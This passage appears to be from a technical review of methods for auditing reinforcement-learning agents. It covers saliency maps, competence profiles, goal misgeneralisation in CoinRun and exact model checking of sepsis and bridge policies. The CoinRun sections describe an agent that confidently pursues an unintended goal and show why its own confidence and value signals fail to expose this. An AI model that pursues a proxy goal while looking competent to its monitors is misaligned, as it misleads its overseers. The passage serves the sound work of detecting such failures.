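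Attention to a feature also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent will fail when that feature changes. The A2C and PPO agents gave the bricks about 20% of their attention but performed just as well when the colour changed. They may have used the bricks' positions, or the 20% may have been an artefact. The saliency methods agreed that bricks were important to DQN and QR-DQN, but SmoothGrad also gave bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO than the other methods did. An auditor who used only SmoothGrad might have expected those agents to fail too, but the colour test would have corrected this.

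The profiles separated the algorithms clearly in all four games, with scores of 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). But the colour test covered only Breakout, so it is unclear whether the differences in the other three games affect behaviour.

### Two balls in Pong

For the second case study, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained 50 A2C agents on each. The first was the normal game. The second added a ball worth no points. In the third, the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it.

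The agents gave more attention to the normal ball when the extra ball earned nothing, and more to the extra ball when it earned points. The profiles of the two groups were almost completely separate, at 0.97 on the same scale. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it. The pattern was the same when the researchers swapped the balls' colours, so colour did not explain it.

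Saliency therefore predicted a preference, but it is less clear that it revealed a weakness. The researchers describe the attention to the worthless ball as misallocated. However, both balls start in the middle of the screen and move in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions. Until one of them hits a paddle, an agent could infer the height of either ball from the other, so the worthless ball could be a useful clue. The trials counted the agents' choices rather than the points they lost. Removing the worthless ball halfway through a rally would show whether the agents were using it, and comparing their scores with and without it would show whether its presence lowered their scores.

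All four saliency methods agreed on the preferred ball, but LRP showed the largest difference. The other three placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background and gave the agent's displayed score a larger share than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that saliency from the paddle spills over onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. The agents might also have used the score to estimate the value of a state, as Huber and colleagues' benchmark suggests for other games. Changing the displayed score in this version of Pong would test whether they did. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method partly because it concentrates on objects, but this doesn't guarantee that its maps are faithful to how the agent makes decisions.

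### A simulated arm that learned where the buttons were

In the third case study, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles. Their inputs included vision and proprioception (information about the body's own position and movement). In one task, the agent used a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. In the other, it had four seconds to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display.

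The agents gave vision more attention than proprioception in the parking task, but less in the button task. The researchers suspected that the button agents had memorised where the buttons were, since the buttons never moved. They therefore trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. The new agents gave the buttons significantly more attention (p = 0.009). The gradient method also showed them giving the buttons more attention, but the difference wasn't significant.

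This supports the idea that fixed buttons make vision less necessary, but it doesn't show that the original agents would fail if the buttons moved. To test that, the researchers would have had to move the buttons for those agents and count the misses. The air traffic agent needed the same test for its no-fly zone. The new agents' greater attention to the buttons also didn't mean they were more competent. They scored −4.5 on average in their harder task, compared with 76.4 for the original agents in theirs.

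### From a highlighted object to audit evidence

Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to choose what to test in an image classifier. The classifier recognised horses very well, but its LRP maps highlighted a source tag in the corner of certain photographs. Editing the images provided evidence that the classifier relied on this tag. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

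An auditor can do the same with the hospital robot. Suppose a map highlights the yellow tape around the forbidden strip. The auditor first writes down a prediction, for instance that the robot will enter the strip more often if the tape is grey, because with four saliency methods to choose from, it is easy to find a map that fits the result afterwards. The auditor then runs the same robot, without retraining, 1,000 times with yellow tape, 1,000 times with grey tape, and 1,000 times with yellow tape and an equally large grey patch elsewhere. If the robot enters the strip in 1%, 30% and 1% of runs respectively, it relies on the tape's colour to stay within its constraint. If the rate is 1% in all three conditions, the auditor should drop the claim that the robot relies on the colour, however strongly the map highlights the tape.

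The test also has to include any input that the constraint depends on, even if the map doesn't highlight it, because every method can give a low score to something important. For example, blurring an area of uniform colour doesn't change it, so a blur can't reveal that the agent relies on that area.

The air traffic agent has only six inputs, so an auditor can change each one in turn and doesn't need a saliency map. The Pong agents receive four screens of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 numbers, so a map can save a lot of work by suggesting which objects to change first.

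## Game and locomotion agents mapped by where their competence fails

Saliency maps can suggest which inputs to change in a test, but an auditor also has to decide which situations to test, and an average score helps little with that. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes an agent trained for a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. In 1,000 runs, the agent achieved its objective 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and ran out of time in the rest. Its success rate could be the same whether it succeeded about a third of the time in every situation or nearly always in some and never in others. The researchers therefore treat competence as a profile of measurements that varies between situations. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) sets out seven such measures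 and adds agents for Breakout and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

### Seven measurements at every step

At each step of a run, the framework computes up to seven numbers, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Which numbers it can compute depends on what the agent's training algorithm has learned.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $2V_{[0,1]}(s_t) - 1$ | State values |
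| Goal conduciveness | $\sin\big(\arctan\big(100\,\tfrac{d}{dt}V_{[0,1]}(s_t)\big)\big)$ | State values over recent steps |
| Incongruity | $r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$, divided by the range of rewards | State values and actual rewards |
| Confidence | $1 - 2J$ | Action probabilities |
| Riskiness | Best Q-value minus worst, or $2(p_1 - p_2) - 1$ | Q-values or action probabilities |
| Stochasticity | $1 - 4\lvert D - 0.5 \rvert$, averaged over actions | A predicted distribution of returns for each action |
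| Familiarity | $1 - \tfrac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d(\hat{s}^{\,i}, \hat{s}^{\,j})$ | *K* models that predict the next state |

$V$ is the agent's estimate of its future return, and $V_{[0,1]}$ is the same estimate rescaled so that the lowest value in all the recorded runs is 0 and the highest is 1. Goal conduciveness is based on the slope of this estimate, so it is positive while the estimate is rising. Incongruity is the difference between the agent's estimate one step ago and the reward it has since received combined with its new estimate.

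Confidence depends on how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities $p_i$ over *n* actions:

$$J = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$J$ is 0 when one action is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For riskiness, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest action probabilities. $D$ measures the spread of the predicted returns. It is 0 when the agent predicts a single return, and 1 when it puts half the probability on the lowest possible return and half on the highest. For familiarity, $K$ separately trained models each predict the next state $\hat{s}$, and $d$ is the distance between two predictions. The models should agree in parts of the environment that the agent has explored well.

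Two of these formulas can miss what they are meant to find. The probability version of riskiness ignores every action ranked below the second-best, as does the formula that Huber and colleagues used to choose clips. With probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, riskiness is −1, the lowest possible score, although the agent almost rules out the third action. Stochasticity is also −1 when *D* is 1, so an even gamble between the best and worst returns gets the same score as a certain outcome. An auditor looking for danger would do better to use *D* itself.

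### Three agents and their profiles

Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately limited training so that the agents would have weaknesses to find, then ran each agent 1,000 times. The Hopper agent was very consistent, with an average reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of 105. The Breakout agent averaged 110 with a standard deviation of 143 and often got stuck bouncing the ball in an endless loop when only a few bricks were left.

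Yet the Hopper agent's average confidence was only −0.8, while the StarCraft agent, which usually failed, averaged about 0. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Hopper's actions are continuous and need a different confidence formula, and because its training algorithm rewards varied actions. Even with identical formulas, low confidence would not prove incompetence. The best constrained policy for the hospital robot chooses between its two corridors at random, so if those are its only actions, its confidence at the fork is −1.

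Changes in confidence within one agent are more informative. The Hopper agent's confidence in controlling its foot joint rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. The StarCraft agent was confident when it commanded Banshees, a type of attack aircraft, but not when it commanded siege tanks, which gives an auditor a specific weakness to investigate.

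### Grouping runs to find the conditions behind success and failure

The framework then groups runs with similar measurements, without using their scores or outcomes. For StarCraft, Sequeira and colleagues compared runs by dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to find their best match. An algorithm then merged the most similar runs into clusters. The agent's goal was to destroy a command centre, and it could capture buildings on the way to gain tanks or Banshees. These are six of the seven clusters:

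| What happened | Average value | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marines won Banshees, which destroyed the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Marines attacked an unprotected command centre, or attacked another building and died | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marauders attacked the command centre or another building and failed | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marines won tanks and then died attacking another building, while the tanks wandered | −0.69 | −0.26 |
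| Marines captured both buildings and won tanks, then wandered | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| Marauders won tanks, then wandered | −0.71 | −0.37 |

The seventh cluster had only three runs, in which the agent won Banshees but lost all its marines. The clusters show that the agent's behaviour depends on its starting troops (marines or marauders) and on which reinforcements it wins. Tanks are a clear weakness, because the agent rarely did anything useful after it got them. Confidence hardly differs between the first two clusters, although the second includes runs in which the marines died.

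An auditor should therefore add the success rate and the number of constraint violations for each cluster, especially since none of the seven measures refers to a constraint. To test whether a condition causes the behaviour, the auditor can also replay the same scenarios with different starting troops or reinforcements.

The Breakout clusters are less convincing. The standard criterion favoured 14 clusters, but the researchers chose five for a better balance of number and size. All 70 runs in one cluster scored 359 points and lasted 740 steps, and all 63 in another scored 37 points and lasted 166 steps. These are probably two runs repeated many times, so cluster size is weak evidence of how robust the behaviour is. The lowest average value was in a cluster of late-game runs with few bricks left. Low estimates are partly correct there whatever the agent's skill, because few points remain to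 be won.

### SHAP values and a sudden loss of confidence

To trace an unusual measurement to elements of the scene, the researchers use SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The share of player *i* is

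$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all players, $S$ is any group without player *i*, and $v(S)$ is what that group achieves alone. The Shapley value is the average amount that player *i* adds when the players join one at a time, over all possible orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so the second to join always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

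For SHAP values, the players are a model's input features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one. If the average predicted confidence is 0.7 and the prediction for one moment is 0.1, the SHAP values divide the drop of 0.6 among the features.

Sequeira and colleagues described each StarCraft scene with 529 features, such as unit types, distances and current orders, and trained decision-tree models to predict each measure from these features. The models for goal conduciveness and incongruity were too inaccurate to use. In one run, confidence in commanding Banshees dropped suddenly at about step 85. The SHAP values and the replay showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre while the ground troops were fighting marauders. The researchers concluded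 that the aircraft had to help the troops, and suggested keeping ground troops out of fights when aircraft are available.

This explanation is plausible but untested. SHAP values explain the decision-tree model, which may use different information from the agent's network. Some features also describe the agent's own orders and movements, so whatever lowered confidence could also have made the aircraft turn. An auditor could return the simulator to step 85, remove the marauders and see whether confidence recovers.

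Even an accurate explanation of a value estimate explains only a forecast, as with the air traffic agent's saliency maps. Beechey and colleagues add that explaining an agent's choice doesn't explain the outcome either. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The arrow on a road sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect how far it travels.

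### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

Six of the seven measures come from the agent's own value estimates or action probabilities, and only incongruity also uses actual rewards. An agent that is confidently wrong can therefore look competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

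When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes were therefore probably accidental, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

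Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of the agent separately. The critic, which estimates values, gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates across 950 images. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor, which chooses the actions, kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases. The actor had learned a different goal from the critic, so even a perfect explanation of the critic would have given the wrong goal for the actor.

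### Which measures could have revealed the failure

Sequeira and Gervasio describe their framework as a form of self-assessment, and it only partly solves this problem. Incongruity uses actual rewards, and familiarity uses separate models of the environment. Neither paper tests the measures on an agent known to pursue the wrong goal, but the CoinRun results show how several of them would probably behave.

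Value and goal conduciveness would look healthy as the agent approached the end of the level, because its estimates are highest there. Incongruity seems more promising, since the agent expects a reward at the wall and gets none. But it compares only one step with the next. Suppose the agent stands at the wall with an estimated value of 10. With Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, incongruity before scaling is

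$$0 + 0.999 \times 10 - 10 = -0.01$$

Dividing by the reward range of 10 gives −0.001, which is too small to notice. If the run times out after 1,000 steps and the auditor gives the final state a value of zero, the last step scores −1, but this changes the run's average by only 0.001. Comparing the estimate with the total reward that followed would reveal the error immediately.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence more directly. It let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. One of the five measures used was entropy, on which the framework's confidence is based. Asking for help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly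 better. Riskiness would probably have the same problem as confidence, because it uses the same probabilities for this type of agent.

An earlier study, *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020), found that entropy was also unreliable at detecting unfamiliar CoinRun levels. Across eight fully trained agents, a random state from a new level had higher entropy than one from a training level 52% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

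The agent's internal state may not contain the information needed to detect its failure. Trinh and colleagues trained two helper models, on levels where the coin had been moved, to decide when to switch control to an expert. The helper that received the screen image switched to the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that received only the agent's internal features switched 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, apparently because it had learned to switch near ledges. The researchers suspect that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no measure based on those features could show that the agent had missed the coin.

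Measuring stochasticity and familiarity requires models that this agent didn't have. Familiarity might not have helped anyway, because a moved coin changes few pixels and doesn't affect how the character runs and jumps. Trinh and colleagues applied a separate anomaly detector to the screen, and it did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures.

### Testing and training for the intended goal

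An auditor can easily find the failure by moving the coin and comparing how often the agent gets it with how often a policy that ignores coins does. Changing one element of a state can also show what a critic has learned. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes experiments that do this in the survival game Crafter and record the effect on the value estimate. The critic had learned, for example, when the agent could collect a diamond. But an auditor also has to test the actor, as the permeable wall showed.

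More varied training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. Designers can also train on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), this method was more robust in grid worlds than ordinary random variation, but it did not always work.

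Armstrong and colleagues instead used unlabelled images from the new levels to generate two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. After a person chose the right goal and the agent trained further, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, with no person choosing between them, got the coin in 65.42%.

These remedies require someone to suspect which goals training has confused, and that can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Giving each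 object a single score correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Agents trained on a new goal also kept preferences from earlier training. An auditor should therefore ask for the full training history and include earlier goals among the test objects.

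## A sepsis treatment policy with an optimal score and doubtful reasons

Researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's wrong goal by moving the coin and counting what happened. An auditor who has only a simulator has to count outcomes this way, but with a complete mathematical model of the environment, including the probability of every transition, a computer can calculate how often the agent will succeed or break a rule. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this technique, called probabilistic model checking, to an agent that recommends treatment for sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can cause organ failure. The agent achieved the highest survival rate possible in the model, but Gross suspects that it chose treatments for poor reasons.

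### Calculating a probability by hand

A model checker takes a Markov decision process and a question about it, written as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The operator ◊ means "eventually", so P(◊ survived) is the probability that the patient eventually survives. The operator U means "until", so P(¬critical U survived) is the probability that the patient survives without ever being in a critical state.

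Gross gives a small example with four states. With names added, it looks like this:

| State | Treatment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | A | Critical (0.7) or survived (0.3) |
| Admitted | B | Critical (0.4) or died (0.6) |
| Critical | A | Survived (0.8) or died (0.2) |

The probability of survival depends on who chooses between A and B. A fixed policy settles that choice, and the decision problem becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. If $x_s$ is the probability of eventually surviving from state $s$, and $T$ gives the transition probabilities, then

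$$x_s = \sum_{s'} T(s, \pi(s), s')\, x_{s'}, \qquad x_{\text{survived}} = 1, \quad x_{\text{died}} = 0$$

For a policy that always chooses A, the critical state has $x = 0.8$, and admission has $x = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$. Choosing B at admission gives $x = 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. These are the only policies, so the probability of survival must lie between 0.32 and 0.86. The probability of surviving without a critical phase is 0.3 under A and 0 under B.

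The method also works for models with loops, which real models contain. Suppose critical patients survive with probability 0.7, die with probability 0.2 and return to the admission state with probability 0.1. A patient could then return any number of times, but the survival probabilities from admission, $x_0$, and from the critical state, $x_1$, still satisfy two equations, $x_1 = 0.7 + 0.1x_0$ and $x_0 = 0.3 + 0.7x_1$, which give $x_0 \approx 0.849$. Simulating 1,000 patients would instead give an estimate with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

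The checker can test a limit on the chance of any violation in the same way. If the model exceeds the limit, the checker can produce a counterexample, which *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) defines as a minimal part of the model that contains the violating behaviour.

### Building only what the policy can reach

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables, so a full model may not fit in a computer's memory. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that avoids building the full model. The tool starts from the initial state, queries the trained network for an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished Markov chain to Storm, an existing model checker.

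In one test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. The full model had 119 million transitions, and the model checker Storm ran out of memory. Storm could check the chain for one trained policy, which had 29 million transitions, but a 12 by 12 grid was still too large. In another test, an agent crossed a frozen lake where only a third of its moves went as intended. The calculation showed that it fell into the water with probability 0.18 and could fall from only one position. An auditor with 100 recorded runs would have had to infer both facts from about 18 falls.

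The tool also labels states as it builds the chain. A label can describe the patient, the action the policy chooses in that state, or the input that most influences that choice. The auditor can then ask for the probability that a patient ever reaches a state with a given label, which extends explanations of single decisions to whole trajectories.

### The sepsis benchmark and its bounds

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the model from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They divided time into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient conditions into clusters. The model has 716 states, three of which represent survival, death and the end of the episode. Each cluster has 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and recent treatment, with values taken from the centre of the cluster. An action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one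 of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), for 25 possible treatments. Gross added a starting state that leads to the others in proportion to how often patients were admitted in each condition.

Before looking at any particular policy, Gross calculated the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. "Severe organ failure" here means an organ-failure score (SOFA) in the top quarter, and lactate is a blood marker of metabolic distress.

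| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

These bounds help in judging a score. In this model, a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78% survival, the same as the doctors' estimated policy, so a policy with 80% survival would be only slightly better than random. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the random policy does well because the model excludes treatments that doctors rarely used.

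Some other bounds are easy to misread. No policy can reduce the probability of severe organ failure below 0.4428, which Gross describes as largely unavoidable. But this figure includes patients who already have severe organ failure when they are admitted, so it doesn't show how many deteriorate despite good treatment. Gross also calculates that at least 5.04% of patients die without ever having severe organ failure, "even under the most favorable policy". A policy could reach that minimum by making patients sicker before they die, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean better treatment.

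The calculations are exact for the model, but the model is an estimate. If doctors used a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, Choudhary and colleagues replaced its effect with the average effect of the treatments doctors used more often. With a threshold of 5 instead of 20, the best possible survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, probably because the optimal policy exploited rare treatments that happened to turn out well. A higher threshold reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose two treatments each save 80% of patients, and the records contain 25 patients for each. The one with the better record will appear to save about 84.5% of patients on average. An optimal policy makes many such choices, so 0.8751 is probably too optimistic even for patients just like those in the records.

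### Training with the answers available

Storm can compute an optimal policy for this model directly, but that policy only lists a treatment for each numbered state, so it can't be used for a patient who doesn't belong to one. Gross therefore trained a neural network that takes the 47 features as inputs. Training began with behavioural cloning, in which the network learned to imitate Storm's policy, and continued with 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning under a shield.

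A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that breaks a rule. A shield for the hospital robot might block every step onto the yellow strip. Gross's shield was much stricter and replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly chosen optimal one, so the agent never experienced the consequences of a worse treatment.

Under the trained network's policy, the probability of survival was 0.8751, the maximum possible. The network was trained on the correct answers throughout, so this shows that it learned them, not that reinforcement learning discovered a good treatment strategy. The result is still informative because Gross calculated it for the network's own choices. All 717 states were reachable under the policy, although the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. A worse choice in any of these states would have lowered the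 survival probability, so the network's choices must be optimal throughout the model, apart from losses too small to affect the fourth decimal place.

In the labelled chain, the policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of states, and 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving any. It gives the maximum dose of both fluids and vasopressors in only 2.8% of states, but about 10% of patients reach one of those states.

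The treatment names may mislead in some states, however. If the records support only one treatment in a state, the other 24 have the same effect there by construction. All 25 are then optimal, so an auditor can't infer from the network's choice which treatment would be sensible for a patient. A count of how often the policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure should therefore exclude such states.

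### Removing and shuffling inputs

Gross used two methods to find out which inputs the policy depends on. The first was feature pruning, which *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) had combined with model checking. Pruning a feature sets all its weights in the network's first layer to zero. The tool then rebuilds the Markov chain, and the change in the probability of interest measures the feature's importance. In Gross and Spieker's tests, pruning one agent's x-coordinate lowered its probability of avoiding collisions from 0.68 to 0.25. A taxi agent that lost one coordinate of the passenger's location still completed two jobs with probability 1. The probability of interest can also be that of a violation. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of platelet stocks, measures an input's importance by how much removing it raises the probability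 of running out.

The second method, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the states, keeps the other features fixed, and measures how much the policy's choices change. It leaves the weights alone and can rank the features separately for each state.

The most important feature under both methods was input_4hourly, which Gross describes as the total fluid dose from the previous four hours. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other feature, and it had the highest permutation importance in 93.4% of states. Gross also calculated that every patient reaches a state where it ranks first, but this adds little, because such states are so common that a patient is unlikely to avoid them all. The probability that it ranks first at every decision in a patient's stay would be more informative.

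Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition. If so, it could fail for patients whose condition and past doses are related differently than in the model.

### Other explanations for the same result

The policy is optimal in every state of the model, so its dependence on this feature causes no errors there. The concern is only about patients outside the model. The evidence also doesn't show that the policy follows a dosing habit, because neither method measures the direction of a feature's effect. A feature ranks first if changing it changes the treatment, whether a high previous dose leads to more fluid, less fluid or no consistent pattern.

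Ranking features one at a time also understates the influence of anything measured by several features. Suppose the previous dose has a weight of 3 in a decision, and ten overlapping measurements of organ function have a weight of 1 each. The dose ranks first in both tests, but the patient's condition has more than three times as much influence in total. To check whether the policy neglects the patient's condition, an auditor can shuffle all the condition features together and recalculate survival. If the policy follows dosing history instead, survival should hardly fall.

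The feature may also serve mainly to tell the states apart. Storm's optimal policy uses only state numbers, and the network had to reproduce it from 47 features. Suppose three states have previous doses of 0, 500 and 1,000 ml and lactate values of 2, 4 and 6, and the correct treatments are A, B and A. One network could learn "B if the dose is near 500" and another "B if lactate is near 4". Both would be optimal for these three states, but they would choose different treatments for a new patient with a dose of 500 and a lactate value of 6. If this explanation is right, Gross's worry about new patients remains, but the fault is memorisation rather than a dosing habit.

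The scale of the inputs could also explain why the network depends on the dose. If the inputs were in ordinary clinical units, 1,000 ml of fluid multiplied by a weight of 0.01 would contribute 10 to a sum, while a lactate value of 4 with the same weight would contribute 0.04. Pruning the dose would then have a much larger effect than pruning lactate, and training might favour the dose from the start. Choudhary and colleagues supply the cluster centres in normalised form, which would largely rule this out if the network received them unchanged. Gross says only that the inputs are derived from the cluster centres, so an auditor has to check the code. Even if scale were the cause, the network would still depend on the dose.

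The most serious possibility is that the "previous" dose is the one doctors chose as the current action. This may happen if the state and the treatment come from the same time interval. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) takes the state from one time window and the treatment from the next. It describes the usual approach as modelling each four-hour interval as a single decision step. Most sepsis studies inherited that approach from a 2018 paper by Komorowski and colleagues, whose design Choudhary and colleagues generally followed. If their "previous" dose is the current one, the feature would indicate which fluid levels doctors commonly gave in each state, and the optimal policy can only benefit from treatments that doctors used often enough. The feature would then help to predict the right answer in the model, but it wouldn't exist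 yet when a real doctor consulted the policy.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An auditor could retrain the network several times from different random starting weights, with all inputs rescaled to the same average and spread, and keep only the networks that reach 0.8751. The auditor could then run these networks on individual patient records instead of cluster centres. For each patient, the auditor would vary the dose feature while keeping the patient's condition fixed, then vary the condition while keeping the dose fixed. Features that include the same dose, such as total fluids, must change with it, or the network will receive combinations that no patient could have.

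| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The policy follows a dosing habit | The recommended dose changes steadily with the dose feature in every network and hardly responds to the patient's condition |
| The feature only tells states apart | The recommendation jumps irregularly, and other features rank first in some networks |
| The feature dominates through its scale | It loses first place after rescaling |
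| The feature contains the current dose | It loses first place when the auditor rebuilds the states and the model with doses from earlier intervals only |

More than one explanation may be correct. Retraining without the feature is also worthwhile but would be less informative. The other 46 features probably still distinguish all the clusters, so the new network could easily also reach 0.8751. That would show the feature is replaceable but wouldn't show how the original network uses it.

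Ren and Liao (2026) ran tests of this kind on two other sepsis policies in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. The policy that received the patient's past doses as an input learned to imitate doctors much more closely than the one that didn't, and its estimated value was slightly higher. Ren and Liao then set lactate to 15 levels from low to very high and kept everything else the same. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. The policy without past doses increased treatment by about 10%, whereas the one with past doses reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels before raising it partway back.

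Ren and Liao suspect that the imitating policy learned from dying patients, whose doctors often withdraw treatment when they switch to comfort care. The records don't label these cases, so this remains a hypothesis. The experiment also doesn't show that past doses caused the problem, because the two policies had different training objectives. A cleaner test would train the same policy with and without past doses. As Ren and Liao acknowledge, a policy that passes such tests follows the guidelines but may not improve survival.

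### Why the benchmark is unsuitable for clinical decisions

Choudhary and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and the clusters discard many differences between patients. The four-hour blocks are another problem. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports from a simulated trial that policies trained on fixed time steps can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular intervals. Evaluation on data with the same fixed steps doesn't reveal this, and an exact calculation in a model built from such steps wouldn't either.

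The reward also omits a clinical constraint that Choudhary and colleagues mention, which is that vasopressor doses should change gradually. Sudden changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a policy that considers only the current state may make them. An auditor could add the policy's last vasopressor dose to each state and calculate the probability that a patient's dose ever jumps from none to the maximum. A policy may need to consider the last dose to meet this constraint, so dependence on dosing history is not always a fault.

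## A bridge maintenance policy whose failure probability was computed exactly

The sepsis policy was optimal in its model, so flaws in its reasons could not lower the survival rate there. In *COOL-MC*, a March 2026 study, Gross examined a less successful policy for maintaining three road bridges. The calculation found failures that a better policy would avoid. Gross also used several explanation tools to look for the policy's faults, and two of the results seem to conflict.

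### Three bridges and one budget

Each bridge has a rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), the scale that US inspectors use, and starts at 7, 8 or 9. Without maintenance, a bridge drops by at most one point a year, and drops become more likely as its condition worsens. A run lasts 20 years but ends early if any bridge fails. Every year the agent chooses one of four actions for each bridge: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 units every four years, and unspent money doesn't carry over.

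The network receives seven inputs: the three ratings, the remaining budget, the year, the year within the budget cycle, and a flag that marks the start of a run. If the year's actions cost *c* in total, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - c/12 & \text{if the run continues} \\ 0 & \text{if the run ends} \end{cases}$$

where 12 is the cost of replacing all three bridges. There is no separate penalty for a failure, which costs the agent only the rewards it would have earned in the remaining years.

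Gross invented most of the deterioration rates, taking only those for ratings 4 to 7 from a published model of the cables that hold up a bridge deck. The results therefore don't show how often real bridges would fail under this policy.

### The exact results

As with the sepsis policy, Gross built the Markov chain for the trained network and had a model checker compute the probabilities:

| Event within 20 years | Under the policy | Lowest possible |
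|---|---|---|
| A bridge falls to poor condition | 36.2% | 0 |
| A bridge falls to critical condition (2 or below) | 11.9% | 0 |
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0 |
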